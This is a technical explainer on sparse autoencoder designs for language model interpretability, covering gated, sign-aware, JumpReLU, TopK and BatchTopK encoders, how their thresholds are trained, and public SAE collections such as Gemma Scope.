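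The third change untied the rows completely, giving the gate and the magnitude calculation their own directions. This variant did slightly worse than the tied one, although it had 50% more parameters. Rajamanoharan and colleagues first described tying as a small improvement. In the main text of the conference version, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, they claim only that it does no harm. The cautious wording seems right for a small difference at one site in a very small model. But they also conclude that every key part of the method was necessary for strong performance, which overstates the evidence for r_mag and tying.

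An untied encoder can match a tied one exactly by learning two parallel rows, so its slightly worse result must come from training rather than from a limit on what it can represent. This is possibly because all three terms of the loss train a shared direction, while only some of them train each separate direction.

There is also a statistical reason to expect little benefit from a second direction. Suppose that x is a feature direction multiplied by the feature's strength, plus Gaussian noise that has the same distribution whether or not the feature is present. Then one linear function of x contains all the information in x about the strength. The best detector compares the value of this function with a threshold, and the best estimate of the strength is computed from the same value, so detecting and measuring need different cutoffs and scales but use the same direction.

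In a real network, the noise comes from other features, and some of them may appear more often when this feature is present. The best direction for measuring the feature could then differ from the best direction for detecting it. An untied encoder can use a different direction for each. Its latents then fire on a wedge-shaped set of inputs, which a later section describes. The extra freedom didn't appear to help in the ablation, but that covered only one small model and can't rule out a benefit.

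In the tied design, the L1 penalty still influences the shared encoder direction. Untying the weights keeps the penalty from affecting the magnitude row, but this produced no improvement. The penalty therefore seems to do more harm through the decoder than through the encoder's direction, at least at this site.

Tying the weights has since become the usual choice. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026), which applies gated SAEs to image networks, calls shared weights with separate norms and biases the standard configuration.

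### Latents that fire on both sides of zero

A gated latent can't output a negative number, so if a network represents "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" as opposite directions, a gated SAE needs two latents for them. In May 2026, Wieciech and colleagues proposed a sign-aware gated SAE that can represent both with one.

Each latent uses its decoder direction d as its encoder row as well. It takes the reading u = d·(x − b_dec) and computes a gate pre-activation π = αu + β, where α is positive. The gate has three settings instead of two:

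- If π > δ⁺, the output is ReLU(ρ⁺u + b_mag).
- If π < −δ⁻, the output is −ReLU(−ρ⁻u + b_mag).
- Otherwise the output is 0.

The interval from −δ⁻ to δ⁺ is called the dead zone. If both thresholds and all the scales are 1 and both biases are 0, readings of −1.5, 0.5 and 1.5 produce outputs of −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The thresholds determine whether the latent fires, and on which side, but they are not subtracted from the output. Wieciech and colleagues call this activation function Bi-Jump-ReLU.

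The two thresholds don't need to be different, because replacing both with their average and lowering β by half of δ⁺ − δ⁻ gives exactly the same latent. Using different scales for the two sides made almost no difference in the experiments. The recommended version therefore has one threshold and one scale per latent.

The loss has the same three terms, but the penalty now applies to how far π lies outside the dead zone on either side. Wieciech and colleagues also stop the penalty and the auxiliary reconstruction from changing d, so only the main reconstruction trains the direction. This separation is stricter than in the original gated SAE.

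They first tested the design on synthetic data with 128 features in 512 dimensions. Each feature was present 5% of the time and could be positive or negative. The table gives results for SAEs with about 9 active latents per input. The last two columns show the multiplier that best matches an SAE's estimates to the true values, so a multiplier above 1 means the estimates are too small.

| Autoencoder | Latents | Mean squared error | Multiplier, positive values | Multiplier, negative values |
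|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 128 | 0.0130 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Gated | 256 | 0.0100 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Signed, with soft thresholding | 128 | 0.0111 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| Sign-aware gated | 128 | 0.0100 | 1.04 | 1.06 |

The sign-aware SAE matched a gated SAE with twice as many latents. The gated SAE with 128 latents could not represent both signs of every feature, and its estimates of negative values were useless. The third row is the most informative about shrinkage. The SAE in that row allows negative outputs but has no gate, and its estimates would need to be about a quarter larger to correct for it.

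Real features may not come in opposite pairs, but few need to for the design to save parameters. If a fraction p of M features belongs to exact opposite pairs, the SAE needs only M(1 − p/2) latents. The full version adds three parameters to the roughly n that each latent already has, so it saves parameters when (1 − p/2)(n + 3) < n, or p > 6/(n + 3). For n = 2,048, that threshold is about 0.3%. It accounts only for parameter count. If a latent has to represent two unrelated features at right angles to each other, even the best shared direction loses half of their squared length.

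Wieciech and colleagues then trained SAEs on a middle layer of Pythia-1B and of SmolLM3-3B, at the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream. They compared sign-aware SAEs with 16,384 latents to gated SAEs with 32,768, at an L0 of 64. The share of variance explained (R²) by the sign-aware SAEs differed from that of the gated SAEs by −0.008 to +0.022. The sign-aware SAEs compared best on MLP outputs and were slightly worse on attention outputs. They had a smaller share of dead latents at all six sites, by 35 to 82 percentage points.

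Dead latents weaken this comparison. On Pythia-1B's MLP output, 74% of the gated SAE's latents were dead, leaving about 8,600 in use. The sign-aware SAE was nominally smaller but had about 16,350 in use, almost twice as many. Gated SAEs can have far fewer dead latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported at least 94% of latents alive at every MLP output they tested in the larger Pythia-2.8B, although their training set-up was different. When Wieciech and colleagues compared SAEs of equal nominal width, the sign-aware design still explained 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points more variance on MLP outputs, but it did no better elsewhere.

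Their ablations do give good evidence that the auxiliary reconstruction helps, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues had not tested by removing it. Without it, about 2 latents were on per input at every value of λ, 98% of latents were dead, and loss recovered fell from 79% to 28%. Changing the weight of the auxiliary term between 0.3 and 3 had little effect on the frontier.

Learning the thresholds can be unstable. On SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, full-width SAEs often collapsed soon after their thresholds began to train, and R² fell as low as −4.3, far worse than always predicting the mean. Resetting the thresholds of dead latents prevented the collapses, though a few full-width runs still got worse late in training.

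The two sides of a latent rarely have opposite meanings. Wieciech and colleagues sampled 150 latents that fired on both sides and had two language models judge examples from each side. Of the 135 cases on which the judges agreed, only 2 were coherent opposites. One of these latents fired on concrete plural nouns on one side and abstract plural nouns on the other. The judges called 64% of the pairs unrelated, about the same as for random pairings. Training matches features that seldom occur together and point in roughly opposite directions, whether or not a person would call them opposites.

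The sign-aware latents act as two-way controls. Wieciech and colleagues raised and lowered each latent's activation and compared the effects on the language model's next-token predictions, with a score of 1 meaning exactly opposite effects. Sign-aware latents averaged 0.83, while random directions and nearly opposite pairs of ordinary gated latents scored below zero. AbsTopK, an ungated design that keeps the K largest activations of either sign, scored at least as well, so the two-way control comes from signed outputs rather than the gate.

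A latent that represents unrelated concepts on its positive and negative sides partly brings back the problem that SAEs were meant to solve. Anyone interpreting such a latent should label the two sides separately, as Cammarata did with neurons.

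## JumpReLU and the separate firing threshold

Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the JumpReLU SAE in July 2024. It computes the same function as a tied gated encoder with positive thresholds, so its main novelty is in the training. Training sets the threshold θ_i by weighing reconstruction error against the number of active latents, instead of leaving it where an L1-trained encoder would put it.

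### A shifted ReLU plus a constant

A JumpReLU latent outputs z_i unchanged if it is above θ_i, and zero otherwise. With H for the step function, which equals 1 for positive numbers and 0 for the rest, the output is z_i H(z_i − θ_i). Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, write the same function as a sum:

JumpReLU(z) = ReLU(z − θ) + θ·H(z − θ)

Below the threshold both terms are zero. Above it, the first term is z − θ and the second adds θ back. With θ = 1, the terms are as follows.

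| z | ReLU(z − θ) | θ·H(z − θ) | JumpReLU(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The first term is an ordinary ReLU latent with its bias lowered by θ, which shrinks its activation. The second is θ times the latent's entry in the on/off code, and it adds back exactly what the first term subtracted. Wright and Sharkey's repair of trained SAEs lacked a term like this.

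If the encoder row has length 1, the latent measures size from a reading of −b_i but fires only when the reading is above θ_i − b_i. Training can therefore move either point without moving the other. The best encoder in the earlier toy case fired above 1 and measured from 0, which corresponds to θ_i = 1 and b_i = 0. This separate threshold adds one parameter per latent.

### Earlier uses of the function

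In 2015, Konda, Memisevic and Krueger used a similar function, called TRec, in autoencoders without encoder biases. Erichson, Yao and Mahoney gave JumpReLU its present name in *JumpReLU* (2019), while studying adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network give the wrong answer. They replaced the ReLUs in trained networks with JumpReLUs, which made the networks more robust but less accurate. Since they didn't retrain the networks, they didn't need a gradient for the threshold.

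*ProLU* (Taggart) brought an activation function like JumpReLU's to SAEs in April 2024, three months before the JumpReLU SAE. A ProLU latent takes a reading m with no encoder bias added and outputs m if both m and m + b are positive. A negative b therefore sets a threshold at −b, and a positive b has no effect. The true derivative with respect to b is zero, so Taggart tried two substitutes. The first sets the derivative to 1 whenever the latent is on, as for a ReLU's bias. The second sets it to m whenever the latent is on, and also changes the derivative with respect to m.

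ProLU SAEs had a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity than ReLU SAEs trained with either an L1 penalty or a square-root variant of it. But Taggart still penalized magnitudes. Taggart also wasn't sure why the method worked, since the invented gradients are not gradients of the loss, and suggested that they might happen to push training towards fewer active latents. Gao and colleagues later found that ProLU SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than gated or TopK SAEs at the same sparsity.

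### A loss that is flat on every input

Rajamanoharan and colleagues drop the L1 penalty and charge λ for each latent that is on:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(H(z_1 − θ_1) + … + H(z_M − θ_M))

The sum in brackets is L0. Like the bias of a gate, θ_i appears only inside step functions, both in this sum and in the reconstruction. The derivative of the loss with respect to θ_i is therefore zero on practically every input, and averaging these zeros over a batch still gives a gradient of zero.

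The average loss over all inputs is nevertheless a smooth function of θ_i. Suppose θ_i is 1. In a large dataset, some inputs have a z_i between 1 and 1.01, so raising the threshold to 1.01 turns the latent off on those inputs. Raising it a little further turns the latent off on a few more.

To find the slope of the average loss, raise θ_i by a tiny amount δ. If p_i is the probability density of z_i, the latent turns off on a fraction p_i(θ_i)δ of inputs. On each of them its output falls from about θ_i to zero. Let r be what the other latents leave unexplained, meaning x minus b_dec and minus the contributions of all latents except i. The squared error is ‖r‖² with the latent off and ‖r − θ_i d_i‖² with it on. Since d_i has length 1, turning the latent off raises the error by

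‖r‖² − ‖r − θ_i d_i‖² = 2θ_i d_i·r − θ_i²

and saves λ in penalty. Write Δ_i for the average of this increase over inputs where z_i equals θ_i. Then

slope of the average loss in θ_i = (Δ_i − λ) × p_i(θ_i)

If latents that only just fire reduce the error by more than λ, the slope is positive and gradient descent lowers the threshold. If they reduce it by less, the threshold rises. It settles where they reduce the error by exactly λ. The density determines how steep the slope is, because moving a threshold has little effect if few inputs lie near it.

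### Where the threshold settles

The simplest check uses a single latent that measures its feature perfectly. Let x = g d_i, with z_i = g and no other latents on. At the threshold, g equals θ_i, so d_i·r = θ_i and the increase in error is 2θ_i² − θ_i² = θ_i². The slope is zero when θ_i² = λ, or

θ_i = √λ

This is the hard-thresholding rule from the discussion of the L0 penalty. For λ = 0.25, the rule gives a threshold of 0.5. If a latent's threshold is 0.4, each of its weakest firings reduces the squared error by only 0.16 but adds 0.25 to the penalty, so training raises the threshold.

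Interference pushes the best threshold higher. Take the earlier toy case of a feature that is on for half of all inputs, and suppose that other latents reconstruct the interference, so this latent should output its reading when the feature is on and nothing otherwise. Let q be the probability that the feature is on when the reading is exactly θ. The average of d_i·r at the threshold is then qθ instead of θ, and the slope is zero when

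θ²(2q − 1) = λ

With λ = 0.5, the threshold is about 1.31, while the formula for a perfect reading would give 0.71. Even with λ = 0, the threshold is about 1.17, where the feature is equally likely to be on or off, because firing below that point makes the reconstruction worse on average. The rule therefore accounts for both the penalty for firing and the chance of being wrong.

### Estimating the slope from a batch

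Training never has access to the density p_i or to the exact average at the threshold. It has a batch of N inputs, and almost none of them have a z_i exactly equal to θ_i. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use the inputs that come close. They take a window of width ε centred on θ_i, add up the evidence from the inputs inside it, and divide by Nε:

estimated slope = (1/(Nε)) × sum of (2θ_i d_i·(x − x̂) − λ) over inputs with |z_i − θ_i| < ε/2

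This is a version of kernel density estimation, a standard method that estimates how densely data lie around a point by counting the observations near it. The window can also have another shape, such as a triangle or a bell curve, which gives closer observations more weight. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried several shapes and got similar results, so they kept the rectangle.

The formula agrees with the derivation above even though it uses the actual error x − x̂, which includes latent i's own contribution when the latent is on. The window straddles the threshold, so the latent is on for about half of the inputs inside it. With one perfect latent, inputs just above the threshold have no error and contribute 0 − λ, while inputs just below contribute 2θ_i² − λ. Their average is θ_i² − λ, the expected value.

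An ordinary training program can compute this estimate by backpropagation, with two substitutions. A straight-through estimator is an invented derivative that training uses in place of one that is zero or undefined. The forward pass keeps the real step, but the backward pass treats it as a ramp of width ε. A step of height 1 then has slope 1/ε inside the window, and a jump of height θ_i has slope θ_i/ε. Raising the threshold lowers both, so the derivatives with respect to θ_i are

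- −θ_i/ε inside the window and 0 outside it, for the latent's output;
- −1/ε inside the window and 0 outside it, for its term in L0.

The squared error changes with f_i at a rate of −2d_i·(x − x̂). Multiplying this by −θ_i/ε and adding the penalty's −λ/ε gives (2θ_i d_i·(x − x̂) − λ)/ε, which each input in the window contributes to the estimate. This straight-through estimator has a clear justification because it estimates the slope of the loss that the SAE is meant to minimize, whereas researchers often choose such estimators because they work in practice. ProLU's invented derivatives, by contrast, act on b whenever the latent is on, however far the reading is from the threshold.

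### Choosing the width of the window

The window has to be wide enough to contain some inputs and narrow enough that they resemble inputs at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues rescaled the activation vectors to have a mean squared length of 1, tried a range of widths and settled on ε = 0.001. A latent whose density at the threshold is 1 would then have about four inputs in its window in each of their batches of 4,096.

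*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) reports that if ε is too small, the estimates are so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the SAE doesn't become sparse. At ε = 0.00001, the latent in the last example would have an input in its window about once in 24 batches. A single input is also poor evidence of which way the threshold should move. For one perfect latent at its best threshold, an input in the window contributes −λ if it falls just above the threshold and +λ if it falls just below, so each push is equally likely to go in either direction.

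If ε is too large, the estimates are steady but biased. Lieberum and colleagues report that the resulting SAEs are sparse enough but reconstruct less accurately than they could. The one-latent case suggests why. If inputs are spread evenly across the window, those below the threshold have smaller readings than those at it, so the estimate understates the value of firing. The threshold then settles too high, where θ² − θε/4 = λ, and turns off some latents that would reduce reconstruction error by more than the sparsity penalty. With λ = 1, the correct threshold is 1, and the equation gives 1.0001 for ε = 0.001 but 1.13 for ε = 1.

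Latents have different densities, so no single bandwidth suits them all. Rajamanoharan has acknowledged that one bandwidth can be too wide for some latents, and that adapting it during training would require a reliable method. Still, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the default transferred fairly reliably to other models, layers and sites once they had rescaled the inputs.

The implementation trains the logarithm of θ_i, which keeps the threshold positive. It also applies a ReLU to the pre-activations first. This doesn't change the output, but it stops negative pre-activations from affecting the estimate if a threshold falls below ε/2 and the window extends below zero. Thresholds start at 0.001, so a new JumpReLU SAE behaves almost exactly like a ReLU SAE.

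### What the other weights learn

The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply the invented derivatives to θ_i and not to z_i, so the encoder rows, biases and decoder get no gradient from the penalty and train only on reconstruction error. This removes the direct cause of L1 shrinkage from the whole SAE, because nothing rewards a smaller magnitude.

Scaling the encoder down and the decoder up also no longer reduces the penalty, because L0 counts active features regardless of their size. Rajamanoharan and colleagues fixed the length of the decoder vectors anyway, and later found that removing this constraint did not change the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

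With this division of labor, training ignores one effect of the encoder row w_i. Tilting w_i changes the latent's magnitude and also moves some inputs across the threshold, but the gradient for w_i includes only the first effect. The gradient for the bias b_i has the same omission, which is harmless once the threshold has settled. Changing b_i moves inputs across the threshold just as changing θ_i does, and at that point such crossings neither help nor hurt on average. Tilting w_i, however, could replace useless firings with useful ones while keeping their number the same. Training therefore chooses the direction for measuring the feature and adjusts detection through a single number per latent. This loses nothing if the best direction for measuring is also the best for detecting, as in the Gaussian case discussed under the gated encoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say only that the missing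 gradient is not necessarily a problem, and note that TopK SAEs also train their weights purely for reconstruction.

Dead latents are a more practical concern. A latent that is never on gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, as in a ReLU SAE, and its threshold moves only if an input lands in the window around that threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their JumpReLU SAEs without resampling or an extra loss term and still found few dead latents.

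### Training to a chosen L0

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) calls the lack of direct control over sparsity a major drawback of JumpReLU SAEs. A researcher who wants 50 active latents per input has to guess a value of λ, train an SAE, see what L0 results and try again. The JumpReLU paper already included a remedy, which replaces the penalty with

λ(L0/T − 1)²

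where T is the target. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, this gave L0 values close to their targets and a frontier similar to that of the original loss.

The slope of this penalty, 2λ(L0/T − 1)/T, is in effect the amount that one more active latent adds to it. The slope is zero when L0 equals T. There, thresholds would still fall if borderline latents reduced the error at all, so we should expect L0 to settle slightly above the target. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, used this penalty with a target of 256 and got 269.5, about 5% over. When they added random noise to the pre-activations, L0 ranged from 122 to 331 for the same target, depending on the amount of noise. A learned threshold controls sparsity only indirectly, through the distribution of pre-activations, so anything that changes that distribution can change L0.

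If the penalty applies to each input separately, as in the published formula, it also discourages the SAE from using more latents on complicated inputs. For example, an SAE that uses 50 latents on half of its inputs and 150 on the other half meets a target of 100 on average, but still incurs a penalty of λ/4 on every input. Yet Lieberum and colleagues say they chose JumpReLU partly because it can use more latents on complicated inputs.

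In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use a similar penalty, (2λ/T)(L0 − T)². They chose the scaling to roughly match the gradient of the ordinary L0 penalty when L0 is twice the target, but by their formula the gradient is four times as large there, and the two match when L0 is 25% above the target. They also added a second penalty on latents that fire very often. The same invented derivatives work for this penalty, because a latent's frequency is the average of its on/off value over a batch. An aggressive version eliminated every latent that fired more than 10% of the time.

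*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, instead keeps the plain L0 penalty and adjusts λ automatically during training until L0 reaches the target. It starts with thresholds of 1 and uses a window of width 1, a thousand times the usual width. These values suit the scale of its synthetic data and are not recommendations for language models, but they show how much the right width depends on the data.

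### Difficulties in practice and a revised method

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) also reports trouble training thresholds, though in an adapter rather than an SAE. The adapter steers a language model by changing the activity of sparse features. With a JumpReLU in place of the adapter's ReLU, the thresholds trained effectively only at learning rates about a thousand times higher than the other weights could tolerate. With limited tuning, the JumpReLU version did no better than the one with an L1 penalty. More tuning might have helped, but the difficulty is consistent with how little data each threshold learns from.

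The post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* (2025) reports that most practitioners avoided JumpReLU SAEs because BatchTopK SAEs were much easier to train. It recommends a revised method that Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) published in *Circuits Updates* that January, and announces that SAELens, a widely used open-source library, now supports it. Conerly and colleagues presented the method in informal notes, without sample code, benchmarks or theoretical justification, and the post suggests that most researchers ignored it for this reason.

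*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) follows this method and still uses −θ_i/ε as the threshold's pseudo-derivative inside a window. It also adds a small penalty for dead latents, based on their pre-activations, to give them a training signal they would otherwise lack.

### Public collections of JumpReLU autoencoders

JumpReLU's main influence has been through large public collections of trained SAEs, which let researchers study a model's latents without training their own. Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope in 2024, with SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for selected layers of the 27B model. It has over 2,000 SAEs, counting versions with different sparsity separately. Training them took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the stored activation vectors filled about 20 pebibytes of disk.

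Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, on 19 December 2025. It covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to about a million latents per SAE and target L0 values from 10 to 150. McDougall and colleagues kept both ε and the initial thresholds at 0.001, but increased λ to its full value over 50,000 training steps instead of 10,000.

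*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced the Qwen3-Instruct SAE collection in June 2026. The collection uses the same ε and a target L0 of 80 or 160. It covers every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models but only the first nine layers of the 8B model. According to the paper, the weights would be released in the following months. The paper also compares the main public collections. Both Gemma Scope releases use JumpReLU, while Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope use TopK, which has no learned thresholds.

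## TopK and BatchTopK, where rank decides which latents fire

A JumpReLU latent fires when its pre-activation exceeds its own threshold, regardless of the other latents' pre-activations. Instead of using thresholds, a TopK encoder keeps the K largest of the M latents' pre-activations unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Whether a latent fires therefore depends on its rank, and its magnitude when it fires is its pre-activation.

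### Keeping the K largest readings

Makhzani and Frey introduced this design in 2013 under the name k-sparse autoencoder, and Gao and colleagues used it for their SAEs on GPT-2 and GPT-4. Their encoder subtracts the decoder bias from the input and has no biases of its own:

z_i = w_i·(x − b_dec)

f_i = z_i if z_i is one of the K largest pre-activations, and 0 otherwise

With K = 2, for example, readings of 5, 4, 0.5 and 0.2 become 5, 4, 0 and 0.

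Every input has K latents on, so K sets L0 directly. A penalty controls L0 less precisely. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (*Cross-Layer TopK*, 2026) trained cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs and predict the outputs of all of a model's MLP blocks from their inputs. With JumpReLU and a penalty targeting 360 active latents, they got 452, about 26% too many.

*AbsTopK* (2025) proves that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each exactly solve a small optimisation problem, which is to find a sparse code f that is close to the readings z in squared distance. Each function corresponds to a different way of enforcing sparsity. TopK allows at most K non-zero entries. Keeping a reading whole adds nothing to the squared distance, while dropping it adds z_i², so the best choice is to keep the K largest readings unchanged and set the rest to zero.

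Distance from z equals reconstruction error only if the decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. When they overlap, TopK can still select a poor set of latents. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, setting K to 2 would not recover the second feature, because interference had already pushed its reading below zero.

TopK produces a jump like JumpReLU's. If K = 1 and the largest reading among the other latents is 4, a latent outputs nothing until its own reading passes 4, and then it outputs the whole reading. In general, a latent's threshold on a given input is the Kth largest reading among the other latents. Gao and colleagues describe their encoder as a JumpReLU with a separate threshold for each input.

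The jump remains because that threshold is usually above zero. The K largest readings are almost always positive at reasonable values of K, so adding a ReLU made no visible difference to Gao and colleagues' training curves. The first rejected reading is usually well above zero too. Like the gated and JumpReLU encoders, TopK therefore separates the level at which a latent fires from the level its size is measured from. In TopK, however, the gap between them varies from input to input, and training can't adjust it for one latent alone.

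### How selection improves without a gradient

The main training loss is the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², with no penalty on the magnitudes. It also doesn't train the selection directly, because a tiny change to the weights leaves the same K latents on unless two are almost tied for last place. JumpReLU training uses a straight-through estimator to estimate the effect of latents switching on or off, while TopK training ignores this effect. Gradients from the reconstruction error reach only the latents that are on.

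Training improves selection anyway, because the same number determines a latent's magnitude and its rank. Let r be what remains of x after subtracting b_dec and the contributions of the other active latents. If d_i has length 1, the squared error is smallest when latent i outputs d_i·r, which reduces the error by (d_i·r)². Training pushes each active latent's output towards d_i·r. Once the outputs are accurate, ranking latents by size roughly ranks them by how much they reduce the error.

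For example, let K = 1, let b_dec be zero, and take the input x = (2, 0). Latent 1 has the correct direction, (1, 0), and a reading of 2. Latent 2 has direction (0.6, 0.8) and a reading of 2.2, so it is the one that fires. The reconstruction is (1.32, 1.76), with a squared error of 3.56. The best output for latent 2 would be d_2·x = 1.2, so gradient descent lowers its reading on this input. Correcting this magnitude also corrects the selection, because once the reading drops below 2, latent 1 fires instead and the error falls to zero.

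This doesn't always work. Suppose the readings are 1 for latent 1 and 1.2 for latent 2. Latent 2 is on and already has its best output, so its encoder row gets no gradient. Latent 1 would reconstruct the input better, but it is off and gets no gradient either. Training first turns latent 2's decoder direction towards the input. The wrong latent may end up learning the feature, unless other inputs raise latent 1's reading.

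A latent that never ranks in the top K has no way back through the main loss. Gao and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary loss, AuxK, for dead latents. It takes the error left by the main reconstruction, e = x − x̂, and has the dead latents with the largest readings (typically 512 of them) try to reconstruct it. If their attempt is ê, the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α typically 1/32. Dead latents thus learn to represent whatever the active latents are missing, for about 10% more compute. Most of the reduction in dead latents came from combining AuxK with a starting point in which each encoder row is parallel to its decoder direction.

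In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 TopK SAEs and transcoders on Llama-3.1-8B without an auxiliary loss. When K was fixed from the start, some latents did not fire until halfway through training, so the researchers began with as many active latents as the activation vector has coordinates and reduced the number to K over the first 10% of training. This gives more latents a gradient while their directions are still forming.

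### What happens when the input is stretched

A TopK encoder without encoder biases responds to the direction of x from the centring point b_dec, and distance affects only the magnitudes. To see why, stretch the input about that point by a positive factor c:

x′ = b_dec + c(x − b_dec)

The new pre-activations are

z_i′ = w_i·(x′ − b_dec) = c w_i·(x − b_dec) = c z_i

Multiplying every reading by the same positive number c leaves their order unchanged, so the same latents fire and every magnitude is multiplied by c. The error vector also becomes c times as long, so the SAE explains the same share of the input's squared distance from b_dec.

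A fixed positive threshold behaves differently. The table compares TopK with K = 2 to an encoder whose latents all have a threshold of 2.

| Stretch | Pre-activations | On under TopK | On with threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.15, 0.06 | 1 and 2 | none |
| 1 | 5, 4, 0.5, 0.2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 5 | 25, 20, 2.5, 1 | 1 and 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |

A bias-free ReLU encoder has the same scaling property as TopK, because all its boundaries pass through b_dec. The thresholds that let JumpReLU exclude noise also make its code depend on scale. (The regions that TopK's comparisons cut out of activation space belong to a family called power diagrams, which the next section covers.)

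The scaling property is desirable if distance from b_dec reflects only the overall intensity of the activation, because distance then shouldn't affect which latents fire. But if activations near b_dec are mostly noise, an encoder should be able to leave all its latents off. TopK can't do that, because it keeps K latents on, with tiny magnitudes, even when the input is very close to b_dec.

In practice, the property often matters less than it does in theory. Gao and colleagues scale every input to length 1 before encoding it, which already removes most differences in overall size. The property no longer holds exactly when the encoder has biases, but adding biases did not change the final reconstruction error in their tests. Training converged slightly more slowly without biases, possibly because of the learning rate.

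### Sharing the budget across a batch

Gao and colleagues say that forcing every token to use exactly K latents is probably suboptimal, and that constraining the average number per token would be better. Some tokens carry more information than others. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimate that the dimension of a language model's activations rises steadily with position in the text, so later tokens may need more latents. Concepts that need unequal numbers of latents cause a related problem, described later.

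*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes the TopK rule. The BatchTopK encoder pools the pre-activations of all B inputs in a training batch and keeps the K·B largest, so each input has K active latents on average but can have more or fewer. The loss is again the squared error plus an auxiliary term for dead latents.

The smallest useful example has two inputs, four latents and K = 1, so the batch has two places to fill.

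| Input | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 4, 0.5, 0.2 | 5 | 5 and 4 |
| Second | 1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | 1 | nothing |

TopK has to drop the 4 from the first input even though it is four times the largest reading in the second. If the decoder directions are at right angles, have length 1 and can reconstruct both inputs fully, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped readings, which is 17.03 for TopK and 2.03 for BatchTopK.

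The gain comes entirely from the first input. On the second, the error rises from 0.74 to 1.74 because no latents fire and the SAE reconstructs the input as b_dec. BatchTopK is better at reducing the total squared error, and inputs far from b_dec dominate that total. Whether any latents should fire on the second input depends on whether its readings are noise or a weak but real feature, which squared error can't distinguish.

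An input's code now also depends on the rest of the batch. If we scale the second input by 6, its readings become 6, 4.8, 1.8 and 0.6. The two largest values in the batch are then 6 and 5, so the first input loses its second latent even though it hasn't changed.

In one BatchTopK SAE trained on real activations, Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active latents per input ranged from 1 to more than 80. A cluster of inputs with very few active latents came from the marker that opens each text, where the model has read nothing yet. A TopK SAE would use K latents even there. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same average L0 on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, but its results against JumpReLU were mixed.

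BatchTopK doesn't penalize magnitudes either, which affects more than reconstruction scores. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared it with an L1 penalty in crosscoders. A crosscoder is like an SAE, but it encodes activations from two models together and gives each latent a separate decoder direction for each model. Researchers use it to look for latents specific to one model, such as features that a base model gained from chat training.

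In a crosscoder, the L1 penalty grows with the lengths of both decoder directions. It can therefore shrink a latent's base-model direction to zero even when the base model weakly represents the feature, which makes the latent look specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues found many such false cases in an L1 crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, but almost none among the chat-only latents of a BatchTopK crosscoder with the same L0 of 100. They attribute this partly to BatchTopK's limit on how many latents can fire, since two latents that duplicate the same information use up two places.

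Another way to relax the fixed count is to share the budget between layers. Zhuo and colleagues rank the latents of all 36 layers of their transcoder together and keep the top 360 for each token. This lowered the unexplained variance to 27.07%, from 27.64% when every layer kept 10 latents. The trained transcoder used about 14 latents in layer 16, one of the hardest layers to reconstruct, and fewer than one on average in the last layer. The selection doesn't depend on other tokens, but the method needs several layers, and an ordinary SAE has only one.

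### One threshold at inference

Selecting across a batch is awkward once training is over. A researcher may want to encode a single token, or a passage whose neighbouring tokens all have similar activations, and the result shouldn't depend on what else happens to be in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the ranking with one threshold for all latents. They take the smallest positive value kept in each of a number of batches and average these minimums:

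θ = average over batches of the smallest kept value

If the minimums in three batches are 4, 3 and 3.5, then θ is 3.5. From then on, the encoder is a JumpReLU with the same threshold for every latent. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also trains with exact BatchTopK and switches to a threshold afterwards.

A fixed threshold can replace batch selection because the cutoff varies little between large, well-mixed batches. With K = 32 and 4,096 inputs, the encoder keeps 131,072 values, and the smallest of them is very close to the largest rejected one. In early experiments on GPT-2 Small, the fixed threshold did slightly better than exact batch selection, which in effect uses a noisier version of the same cutoff.

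The estimate can go wrong if it is made separately for each latent. Zhuo and colleagues tried this with a BatchTopK version of their transcoder, averaging each latent's own smallest kept value over the batches in which it fired. The number of active latents fell from 360 during training to 289 at inference, and unexplained variance rose from 26.98% to 29.04%. (The first figure comes from training data and the second from held-out data, so the threshold may not account for the whole increase.)

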